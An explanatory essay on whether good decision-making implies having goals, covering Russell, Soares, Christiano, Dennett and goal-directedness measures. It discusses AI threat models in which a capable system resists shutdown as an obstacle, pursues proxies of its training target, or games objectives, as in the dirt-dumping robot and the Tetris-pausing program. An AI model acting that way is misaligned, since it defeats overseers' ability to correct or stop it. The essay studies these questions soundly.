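# Good decisions and goals: does a system that reliably decides well already have a goal?

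## Good decisions, objectives and where an objective can sit

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, a good decision is one with a high expected score by some stated objective. Having a goal seems different, because a person with a goal would keep pursuing it even if nobody scored their decisions. Researchers disagree about whether a system that reliably decides well in many situations already has a goal, or whether it could be an excellent decision-maker with no goals of its own. The disagreement matters because people who argue that AI could be dangerous often infer what a system will try to do from how skilled it is.

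*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), published on the website Edge, argued that the fear of machines taking over is closer to religion than to engineering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). In the central passage, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford reprinted, he writes that the main worry is a machine's "ability to make high-quality decisions", not "spooky emergent consciousness". Quality here means the "expected outcome utility of actions taken", and the utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) is "presumably, specified by the human designer".

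Russell argues from this that the designer's utility function may not match what people value, and that any sufficiently capable system "will prefer to ensure its own continued existence" and to gather resources, because both help it carry out its assigned task.

These two problems rest on different assumptions, and the first needs only optimisation. Russell notes that if an objective leaves out some variables, an optimiser will often push them to extremes, and people may care about one of them. Russell and Norvig (1995) give an example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook. If a cleaning robot is scored by how much dirt it picks up, some clever design will carry in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The robot doesn't need a goal for this to happen, because a blind search over cleaning programs that kept whichever one scored best could also find the dirt-carrying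 program.

The second problem is that the word "prefer" attributes the designer's objective to the machine. A designer can score a machine's decisions against an objective without the machine preferring anything, so the definition of decision quality does not imply that the machine has an objective of its own. Perhaps any system capable enough to worry about would have one, which would make the attribution harmless.

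We can set consciousness aside, as Russell does. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason. The chess program Deep Blue surpassed the best human grandmasters, and nobody had to suppose that it felt anything.

### The basic terms, on one example

A route planner has to choose between two roads. Drivers arrive on time on 90% of trips by road A and 70% of trips by road B. The planner picks A.

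An *objective* is a standard that ranks outcomes. Here the objective is "arrive on time", which ranks a punctual arrival above a late one. A *utility function* turns the ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For an all-or-nothing objective, *Decisions under Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an outcome that meets the goal a utility of 1. A late arrival can then have a utility of 0.

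*Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

- Road A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Road B: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

So A is the better decision by 0.2. The choice of 1 and 0 hardly matters. If a punctual arrival is worth *u* and a late one *v*, the gap between the roads is 0.2 × (*u* − *v*), and A is better whenever *u* is larger than *v*. An observer who assumes that the planner maximises some utility over these two outcomes therefore learns from its choice of A only that it prefers arriving on time to arriving late.

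A decision is judged by its expected result, so the right choice can still turn out badly. The driver who takes A arrives late on one trip in ten, but A was still the right choice on that trip. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He could not have foreseen the door, so crossing was rational. *Decision quality* is the expected utility of a system's choices under a stated utility function, so luck does not affect it.

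With more than two outcomes, the utilities themselves can decide the matter. *One-Off Decisions*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, works through a delivery robot that can take a short way past some stairs, with a 20% chance of an accident, or a long way round with a 1% chance. It can also wear pads, which add weight but soften a fall. The authors score each outcome between 0 and 100 and get these expected utilities:

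| | Short way | Long way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With pads | 83 | 74.55 |
| Without pads | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The best decision is the short way with pads. The 80.6 depends on a score of 3 for an unpadded fall on the short way. If that fall had scored above 15, the robot would have done better to leave the pads off, even with the same stairs and the same odds. A decision is good or bad only relative to someone's scores, so it matters whose they are. Poole and Mackworth remark that passengers may hope aircraft engineers make decisions that minimise accidents, but that the utility behind those decisions is often the company's profit.

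A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. *Sequential Decisions*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, gives the example of an umbrella, where "always bring the umbrella" and "bring it only if the forecast is rainy" are both policies. For the planner, "take A" is a policy, and so is "take A unless the radio reports a crash on it". A policy specifies the machine's behaviour without specifying how the machine produces it.

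A *world model* is information inside a system that can be used to predict the consequences of actions. If the planner stores the figures 90% and 70%, it has a very small world model. Russell and Norvig divide this knowledge into how the world changes by itself (traffic builds up at five) and how the system's own actions change it (turning left leads to the bridge). A world model doesn't include a ranking of outcomes, so a planner could contain a map of every road in the country and still have no basis for choosing a route.

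Russell returned to this division of labour in a later comment on Edge. AI researchers, he wrote, work on maximising the expectation of a utility function that somebody else supplies, and "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine might be extremely good at converting the reachable universe into paper clips. Its decisions would be very good if judged by how well they served that objective, but stupid by any ordinary human standard.

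### Three places for "arrive on time"

With the same planner, roads and choice of A, the objective "arrive on time" could sit in at least three places.

The objective could sit with the engineer. Suppose she timed a few hundred trips, saw that A did better, and shipped a device that contains one line: take A. She scores the device by the share of trips that arrive on time, which is 90%. The device stores neither the percentages nor anything that represents being on time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term *design objective* for what a system was built or trained to do well at, to distinguish it from the system's goals. Russell and Norvig's textbook made a similar distinction in 1995. They apply the performance measure from outside the agent, and they note that the goals in a designer's specification need not be represented in the agent at all. Their example is a calculator's square-root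 function, which is right to fifteen decimal places without representing accuracy as a goal.

The objective could also sit in the user's request. A driver types "get me there on time", and the planner works out which road to take. Another driver types "cheapest road" and gets a different answer from the same software. An objective supplied as input is a *given goal*, and a policy that takes one and can be pointed at others is a *goal-conditioned policy*. Russell and Norvig consider this a great advantage in an automated taxi, because specifying a new destination is enough to change its behaviour, whereas a taxi that ran on fixed rules about when to turn would need new rules for every address.

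Or the objective could sit inside the planner and drive its choices regardless of what the engineer scores or the driver types. The planner would then have an *own goal*, meaning a goal of its own. The dispute is about what it takes to have one.

Real software is harder to classify. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, lists GPS route-finding among the search algorithms, which compare many possible sequences of actions. In the textbook version, such a program receives a test for having arrived and a cost for each step, and it returns the lowest-cost sequence that passes the test. The driver supplies the destination and the engineer supplies the cost rule, but the rule is stored in the program and clearly influences which route it chooses. One could call the rule the planner's own goal, or one could call it the engineer's objective, stored in the planner.

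Russell's essay places objectives in more than one of these locations. Under what he calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and build a machine to optimise it, and the fixed objectives he fears are "ones that we ourselves have inserted". He would replace this with machines that are uncertain what people want and learn about it from what people do. Under that plan, human objectives "are in us, and not in the machines", but the machine's job is still to serve them. So even a designer who wants to keep the objective outside the machine has to put something inside that makes the machine act on it. Whether that something is a goal depends on what one thinks a goal is.

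An observer who sees only the choice of A cannot tell the three planners apart, but may still assume they have a goal. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that responds to patches of blue in its camera image and then moves on. Its program may contain no goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world, but an onlooker would conclude that the robot destroys blue objects and be tempted to attribute that goal to it.

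Changing the circumstances separates the planners better. Suppose that B is the cheaper road, and try two changes one at a time.

| Where "arrive on time" sits | Original case | A drops to 50% on time | Driver asks for the cheapest road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the engineer; the device stores "take A" | A | A | A |
| In the driver's request | A | B | B |
| Inside the planner | A | B | A |

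(The second and third planners need an up-to-date world model for the middle change; without one they would carry on down A as well.)

Telling the devices apart is harder than the table makes it look. An engineer who foresaw both changes could add a line to the first device for each, and it would then match either of the other rows. Doing this for every possible history of observations would produce a *look-up table*, a list with one action for each history. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would have about 35^100 entries, so nobody will build one, but they grant that it would do what the designer wants. Conversely, a planner that really was driven by punctuality might take B when the driver asked for the cheapest road, if it could look far enough ahead to predict that drivers who don't get what they ask for delete the app.

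### What the question is

Suppose a system's policy has high expected utility by some scorecard across a stated range of situations. Does the system then have a goal of its own, meaning an outcome it pursues regardless of what its makers built it for or what its users request? If so, is that goal the outcome on the scorecard?

Suppose road A is a motorway. A planner that always heads for the nearest motorway would pick A and score 90%, the same as a planner that aims to arrive on time. If the first planner has a goal, it is to take motorways, and the engineer will discover this the first time the motorway is the slower road. A good score is evidence of what a system brings about in the situations that were scored, but weaker evidence of what it would bring about elsewhere.

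That makes the range of situations very important. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the entrance without it. The beetle does well in the range of situations that evolution covered, and "it wants to seal the nest" is a fair summary there, but the summary fails just outside that range. It is partly a mathematical question whether a wide enough range would rule out every beetle-like system and leave only systems with goals. Related theorems in decision theory show that an agent with consistent preferences can be *viewed* as maximising a utility function, but fitting that description may or may not amount to having a goal.

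The evidence needed to tell whether a system has a goal depends on what a goal is, and there are four main views. The first is that having a goal just means reliably bringing about the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. The second is that a system has whichever goal best predicts its behaviour, if treating it as having a goal predicts better than the alternatives. Ngo and others hold a third view, that having a goal takes more than the ability to pursue one, since a system might be able to pursue any goal it receives and still have none of its own. The fourth is that a goal is a part of the system that represents an outcome and helps cause the behaviour that brings it about.

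## The view that steering reliably to an outcome is having a goal

In 2023, language models were bad at long projects, such as large engineering jobs or a series of novels with lots of foreshadowing, and they showed few signs of wanting anything. Nate Soares (2023) argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that these were more or less the same fact. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so researchers can now check whether they also show more signs of wanting things.

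Soares uses "wants" in what he calls the behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, Soares thinks we might start to talk about its goals, without making any strong claim about its internal mechanisms. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees and implies nothing about feelings. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky kept the definition for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, they write that an AI with wants will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes".

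### From long tasks to wanting

A long task has to leave the world in some unusual state, and the world is large, partly hidden and hard to predict. For example, nobody who sets out to cure a disease knows in advance everything that will go wrong.

Soares had argued in an earlier comment that a plan covering every possible surprise would be too big. Suppose a biologist's next experiment always depends on the result of the last one. If each experiment can come out in two ways, a plan for 50 experiments has 2^50 endings, about a quadrillion, and the biologist will reach only one of them. A surprising result also often makes a scientist rethink the subject, and anyone who wrote out the whole plan beforehand would have to do that rethinking for every possible result. A practical plan therefore has to include an instruction like "run the experiment, think about what happened, and decide what to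 do next", which means it has to include a reasoner.

A system that reliably completes long tasks has to notice each surprise, find a way round it and return to the same target. If each obstacle sent it after something new, it wouldn't reliably hit the target it started with. This is what Soares means by wanting, so he thinks that success at long tasks without any wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. MIRI repeated the claim in its 2025 statement *The Problem*, which describes long-horizon problem-solving as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

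Soares makes no claim about how the system steers reliably to an outcome, though he finds it hard to imagine such a planner without fairly strong optimisation inside. Gillen goes further in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, arguing that the algorithm must contain some model of why actions lead to outcomes and must choose its actions because of the outcome it is aiming for. He thinks the system couldn't otherwise handle new obstacles and still succeed.

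The step from reorienting to wanting is close to a definition, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can plan long tasks out in advance. Whether that claim is true depends on the task. Suppose a chess player memorises a single line of 40 moves, and the opponent makes the expected reply 98% of the time. The player can complete the whole line without thinking at the board with probability 0.98^40, or about 45%. If the opponent makes the expected reply only 90% of the time, this falls to about 1.5%. A long task doesn't need a reasoner if the world is predictable enough, and Soares grants that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might produce a cure for cancer.

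Design work may be another exception. One commenter under Soares's post suggests that a system could produce a rocket design in one go, much as a language model answers a question. Engineers would build a prototype, discover what they had left out of the specification, and ask again. The commenter expects Yudkowsky to reply that difficult design requires tinkering, which already means running into problems and turning back towards the target, even when it happens entirely within the system's reasoning. It is unclear how much design a system could do without tinkering.

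A system also has to keep its target until the task is done, but Soares's argument doesn't require it to keep the target afterwards. Another commenter compares some human wants to an apple-pie business in an idealised economy. The business forms when pies are profitable, works around obstacles while it trades, and dissolves when pies stop being profitable, without trying to preserve itself.

### Wanting something other than the training target

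Soares also claims that a system trained to achieve X has to want something, though not necessarily X. He admits he offers even less argument for this claim.

His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, including through relatives. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them, and in the ancestral environment those wants led to high fitness. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to maximise fitness. That description would have fitted everything the aliens saw, but it would have wrongly predicted what humans would do after they invented birth control, when the same wants no longer led to high fitness. An engineer could make the same mistake about a route planner that actually just heads for motorways.

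Soares expects an AI's wants to be "a tangled web of correlates" of whatever its programmers intended. The 2025 book gives the idea its own chapter, listed in *Resources for Chapter 4* as "You Don't Get What You Train For". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of the post in the comments under it, guesses instead that a system which gets high reward in many contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes with reward. He thinks this tendency grows with general competence and has little to do with long tasks in particular. The human case can't settle this because it is a single example, produced by a process that differs in many ways from machine training. It mainly shows that a mismatch is possible.

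Together, the two claims imply that by the time people notice a system is pursuing the wrong target, they have built what Soares calls a "generalized obstacle-surmounting engine", and a person who tries to shut it down is one more obstacle. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* makes a similar argument about AIs that do hard, novel science. It predicts that the abilities such work requires, combined with the imprecision of training on behaviour, will lead to misaligned goals.

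This conclusion needs skill at X to carry over to the unwanted target, Y. A commenter under Soares's post works out when it would. Say that a system achieves X with probability 1 − ε, so that the events which defeat it have a total probability of at most ε. Let δ be the probability of events that are obstacles to Y but not to X. In the worst case the system fails at all of those too, so it fails at Y with probability at most ε + δ. If ε is 1% and δ is 2%, the system is at least 97% reliable at Y. (This assumes that if it can get past an obstacle on the way to X, it can also get past that obstacle on the way to Y.)

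But people will welcome some targets and fight others. If X is a cure for a disease and Y requires beating determined human opponents, Y has many obstacles that X doesn't. With δ at 60%, the same reasoning guarantees only 39% success. The system could still do much better if the easiest way to learn X were to learn to get past obstacles in general. The commenter finds this plausible, but also finds it plausible that even a very capable system would stay specialised in the tasks it was built for. So Soares needs a further premise about how general the system's skill is, which reliable success at X doesn't establish.

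### Predicting behaviour in new circumstances

The aliens went wrong when circumstances changed, and this kind of failure can be used to test whether a system has a goal. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the position and the rules, then uses the minimax algorithm, which works through the possible continuations, assuming the opponent will always make the best reply. The other looks up its move in a table of every position, which for tic-tac-toe takes only a few thousand entries. Both programs play identically.

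If the winning rule is reversed, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays optimally, while the table loses to almost any sensible opponent. Assuming that a player is trying to win therefore helps us predict the minimax program's moves under the new rule, but not the table's. On this basis, Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has whatever goal best predicts its behaviour.

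Under the ordinary rules, the table handles every opponent as well as minimax does, so on Soares's definition it counts as wanting to avoid losing just as much, as long as the only obstacles are opponents' moves. If rule changes also count as obstacles, the two tests agree. Either way, someone has to choose a range of circumstances before we can say whether the table wants to avoid losing.

Shah acknowledges gaps in the test. If any goal is allowed, "follow this table" predicts the second program perfectly, and "pick actions that begin with the letter A" would be a goal too. He wants to exclude such cases but says he doesn't know of a theory that would do it. The example also depends on the minimax program receiving the new rule as an input. Without that input, it would keep playing to make three in a row and lose. A system that fails in new circumstances may therefore have a goal but lack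 information about what has changed.

Assuming that a system has a goal may also help us predict its behavior only because we know so little else about it. Shah mentions OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game *Dota 2* by playing against itself. Someone who knows how it was trained can guess that it has never met an opponent who stands still to turn invisible, and will probably cope badly with one. If we knew only that it "wants to win", we would expect it to find a way to counter the tactic. If Shah is right about the program, knowing how it was trained gives the better prediction here, even though the program is very good at the game.

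### A chess program and a tipped-over board

Chess programs are the obvious existing example of reliable steering, since they checkmate almost any human, whatever the human does. On this view, they therefore have a goal. Soares and Yudkowsky accept this in a passage of their book that Lawfare quotes, where they say they will describe the chess program Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings.

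One commenter under Soares's post finds it weird to say that the program wants to win. If somebody tips over the board, swaps the pieces in the middle of a game or refuses to carry out the program's moves, the program does nothing about it, because it has no information that a game is taking place in the real world. The commenter argues that if the program still counts as wanting to win, we can't learn anything about how a system will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something. If the program doesn't count as wanting to win, then a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

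*Chess bots do not have goals*, a later post that disputes MIRI's statement, adds that a chess program never protests at illegal moves, baits weak opponents into mistakes or looks for more games to win. Deeper networks and longer training wouldn't change this, because the training environment rewards none of these behaviors, and any capacity used on the real world would be unavailable for finding good moves. Many utility functions match "win the game" on every legal position. Only a few of them would look like trying to win outside the game, and training on legal positions gives no reason to expect one of those.

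The natural reply is that the program's goals concern only the board. A MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* gives a version of this reply in the comments on the post, saying that chess systems are safe because they are not very general, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". A chess program has so few possible outputs that people could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. The staff member adds that MIRI used chess to answer the common objections that AIs will never be better than humans at cognitive tasks and that they will never pursue goals robustly over long periods.

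This reply seems right as far as it goes. A tipped-over board isn't an obstacle the program fails to overcome, since nothing in its inputs or moves corresponds to a physical board. Within legal chess, the program passes both tests. It reaches the same outcome against all sorts of resistance, and "it will play whatever wins" predicts its moves in positions nobody has seen before.

But this reply implies that how well a system steers is separate from how much of the world it steers. A chess program can keep getting stronger without having any goal beyond the board. If its owner threatened to switch it off unless it made a bad move, it would still play the good move, because the threat isn't part of the position. So even if chess programs have goals, we can't infer from their very good decisions that they will resist being switched off. That inference also requires the premise that the system's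 domain includes the switch.

Soares can say that he assumed this premise all along, since he was writing about long tasks in a large and surprising world. That is fair, but then his argument depends more on the breadth of the task, and less on ability, than he suggests. It also narrows the claim that sceptics need to dispute. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Someone could agree that Stockfish has a preference about chess positions and still doubt that any existing system has preferences about the world.

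A defender of the board-only reply imagines a system with a broad domain and a narrow task: a model trained on everything humanity has written, able to output any text, and then optimised extremely hard never to lose at chess. Such a system could reach its target by acting on the world as well as on the board. Another participant pointed out that the easiest way never to lose is never to play, and recalled a program that learned to pause *Tetris* to avoid losing. Stockfish has no actions available off the board, but the *Tetris* program could press a pause button that its programmer had presumably thought of as outside the game.

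### Asking again at every step

The chess program is also relevant to the claim that long plans are too large to write in advance. It takes the current position, returns one move, and does the same after each of the opponent's replies, without ever writing out a plan for the whole game.

Christiano thinks long tasks like this don't require a system that wants anything. In the discussion of Soares's post, he gives the example of a language model that someone asks how to get X in light of all the obstacles so far. If the model is connected to something that can carry out its suggestions, it becomes "a perfectly adequate tool for solving long-horizon tasks", though the model itself may not want X. Another commenter suggests asking, at each point in time, which action would maximise the expected value of X, and doubts that asking many times, as new things happen, is very different from asking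 once.

This does solve the problem of size. The biologist with 50 experiments needs about 50 answers instead of a plan covering a quadrillion possible combinations of results, because nobody has to ask about results that didn't occur.

Soares had considered the arrangement in his earlier comment, where he discussed *oracles*, systems that only answer questions. If someone asks an oracle for a plan to do something very hard, it might find nothing, or run out of memory and time. It might return a plan that involves running some other reasoner. Or it might request observations as they come in and give only the next action each time. Soares says the word "oracle" is falsely reassuring in the last case, because the system is choosing every step and people have to get its aims right just as they would for any other agent.

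This disagreement is partly about which system we mean. The model, the person or program that keeps querying it, and the machinery that carries out its answers form a loop that reorients towards X after every surprise. By Soares's definition, this loop wants X. Christiano accepts that "want" can be defined that way, but says that arguments about AI risk depend on a different kind of wanting, because a user can change this loop's target by changing the prompt.

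Suppose that each answer is the action with the best chance of eventually leading to X, taking all the later steps into account. The sequence of answers then matches what an ideal planner that wanted X would do. The user might lose interest and stop asking, which would be an obstacle to X. If the model can predict its users, the best next action could therefore be one that keeps them asking, even though nobody requested that. Stockfish answers a question of this form at every move but never tries to keep its users asking, only because its calculations cover the chessboard and not the users.

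A weaker claim is that a system that steers reliably to an outcome may have goals without having that outcome as a goal. The commenter who proposed repeated questions describes an AI working towards an objective six months away, with a person who reviews each hour of its actions and rates how good they look for that objective. If this training makes the AI want anything, it seems more likely to want a good rating for the hour than the result in six months. The commenter compares it to a company where a manager cares about the long run and employees may care only about satisfying the manager. Somebody objected that everyone in such a company still wants something, because they want to please a boss. The commenter agreed, but replied that it's very unclear whether any of these wants has to be about the long run.

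A reviewer who sees one hour of work at a time will sometimes mark down the best route to the objective. The commenter accepts that this could seriously reduce efficiency, though it is unclear by how much. If the loss is small, Soares's argument still shows that something has to keep the target fixed for six months, but the manager or a line in the prompt could do that.

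## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

Soares holds that Stockfish wants to win because it wins so reliably. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) relies instead on how well we can predict a chess program's moves by assuming it wants to win. In *True Believers*, he claims that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour, provided the predictions are reliable, and that there is nothing more to having them.

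He calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance* and contrasts it with two others. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do using its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, we have to go back to the physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We ask what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

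A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes that the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest without knowing anything about the opponent's brain or code.

An attributed goal has to predict behaviour better than the other descriptions we have, not just predict it well. Otherwise the stance is easy to abuse. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which we could say stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. This explanation predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but everybody already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power.

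The route-planning device that stores only "take A" makes decisions that are as good as they can be. But "it takes A" already predicts everything the device does, and adding that it wants to be punctual doesn't improve the prediction. On this view, good decisions are a sign of a goal only if the goal predicts them more simply than a plain description of the decisions would.

### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the intentional stance with a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a given system's policy and a utility function, MEG measures how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues that utility function than by guessing at random.

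The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and makes one move. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A mouse could want the cheese and still be bad at getting it, so the measure needs a model of cheese-seeking at every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could attain, MacDermott and colleagues use the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that attains that average. For example, to average 0.6, the mouse must reach the cheese 80% of the time. The model at this level is the policy that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on. Always fetching cheese from the right and fetching it from the left only 60% of the time would give the same average,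 but that policy is excluded because a bias to the right isn't part of wanting cheese.

For a single decision, every policy in the family makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that action), where β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the mouse is equally likely to take either action. As β rises it picks the better action more often, and with a negative β it favours the worse one. Going to the cheese with probability 0.8 corresponds to β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.

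To score a real policy, we find the member of the family that predicts it best and subtract what a random guesser would achieve:

MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

*q* ranges over the family, *d* is the decision, *s* is what the system observed beforehand, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and choices that the real policy produces.

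For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best predictor is the family member that does the same. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln ½ = −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives every choice a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and the score is 0.69. The same calculation fills in the rest of the range:

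| Probability of going to the cheese | Expected utility | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |

Doubling all the utilities changes none of these scores, since half the β then produces the same policy.

The score can be read as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A single correct move scored 0.69, which is ln 2, because the move was twice as probable if the mouse was reliably seeking cheese as if it was moving at random. Ten such moves would add up to 6.9, or odds of about 1,000 to 1.

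MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the maximum score, ln *n* summed over all decisions, if it is the only optimal policy. The score doesn't depend on the mechanism that produces the choices, so a look-up table scores the same as a planner that behaves identically.

But a mouse that reliably makes the worst choice also gets the top score, as the last row shows. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and say that one could give worse-than-random policies negative scores. They keep the unsigned version for simplicity, and think it fits the idea of measuring whether a result could be an accident. That seems reasonable, since a mouse that runs away from cheese every time presumably has some goal. Still, a high score with respect to cheese isn't enough to show that the mouse wants cheese. We also need to know how good its decisions are for getting cheese, and the two mice are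 at opposite extremes on that measure.

The score also differs from predictability. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because it gets the cheese only half the time, and assuming that it seeks the cheese, however strongly, predicts its moves no better than a coin toss.

The "take A" device shows how much this depends on the situations in the test. If road A is always the more punctual road, the device makes the best choice on every trip and scores 0.69, the maximum, with respect to punctuality. MEG compares a goal only with chance, so the score doesn't show that "it takes A" would predict just as well. If A instead drops to 50% on time on half of all days, while B stays at 70%, the device picks the better road on half the days and the worse road, by the same margin, on the others. Its score then falls to 0. A planner that checked the traffic and switched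 roads would still score 0.69.

Good decisions are also weaker evidence of a goal if the task is easy, because more policies do well at it. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row, a reward in the far corner and a wind that sometimes blew the system upwards. They enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four and measured how goal-directed an optimal policy was each time. With respect to the actual reward, the policy scored 37.8 for one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four.

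They then searched many possible utility functions for the one that best predicted each policy, and the scores stayed between 32 and 36. These scores are lower bounds, since the search can miss the best function. The scores didn't vary more because the optimal policies led to the nearest rewarded squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted them better than the real one did. A system's decisions can therefore be optimal for one goal but best predicted by a narrower one.

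### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already compared goals with the kind of rival description that the lectern example requires. An object moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the device hypothesis, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the object. On the agent hypothesis, the object is heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule shifts the odds according to how probable the observed path is under each. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have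 been enough, and the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by nearly 100,000 to 1. This run gave stronger evidence of a goal, despite its worse decisions, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach by simple reactions.

This comparison doesn't require a system to plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go. The network can play at a high level just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing its reactions would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a short description.

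Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead asked how much more likely a policy is to result from choosing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from choosing a policy at random. In small artificial environments, policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to spend less time looping in place and to keep more states within reach. They also tried reward functions that reward only a few states, since a policy has to look further ahead to do well on those.

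### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

For each of these measures, a researcher chooses what to compare a goal with. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system, not an underlying property of the system.

In one run reported by Orseau and colleagues, the object set off towards one balloon, then changed course and went to another. For the same path, the agent hypothesis beat the device hypothesis by hundreds of trillions to one if it allowed the object to switch goals midway, but lost by about a trillion to one if it didn't.

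Rajcic and Søgaard also attack the mouse example directly, with three variations:

- **No cheese.** The grid is empty, so all strategies are equally good at obtaining cheese, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it.
- **The stone.** A stone replaces the mouse. It can't move at all, so its optimal behaviour and its random behaviour coincide.
- **The black hole.** A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

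They worry that a definition in terms of optimal behaviour will count anything as directed towards whatever it can't influence.

A theorem in MacDermott and colleagues rules this out for the first two by showing that a system scores zero with respect to any utility function its decisions can't affect. If the decisions make no difference, every policy has the same expected utility. The family then contains only the most random policy, and subtracting the random guess from it leaves zero. A mouse in an empty grid can't affect whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero. The stone also scores zero, and would even without the theorem, because it has only one option and ln 1 = 0.

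Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is zero in an empty grid. They reply that no behaviour could score higher there, so the theorem shows that all behaviours tie, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise. MacDermott and colleagues say their measure shows the evidence for a goal, and warn that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse in an empty grid may still want cheese, but finding out would require adding cheese to the grid.

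The black hole is less straightforward. If only whether the mouse ends up in the hole counts, every policy does equally well, and the proof's argument gives zero again. But a researcher might also record which side the mouse enters from. A mouse that always goes left then scores 0.69 for a utility function that favours entering from that side. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the verdict depends on how we formalise the situation, and they seem to be right about this, because the theorem settles the case only after somebody has decided which outcomes to distinguish. In the extreme case where the outcomes include the system's own actions, any fixed behaviour will perfectly fit some utility function.

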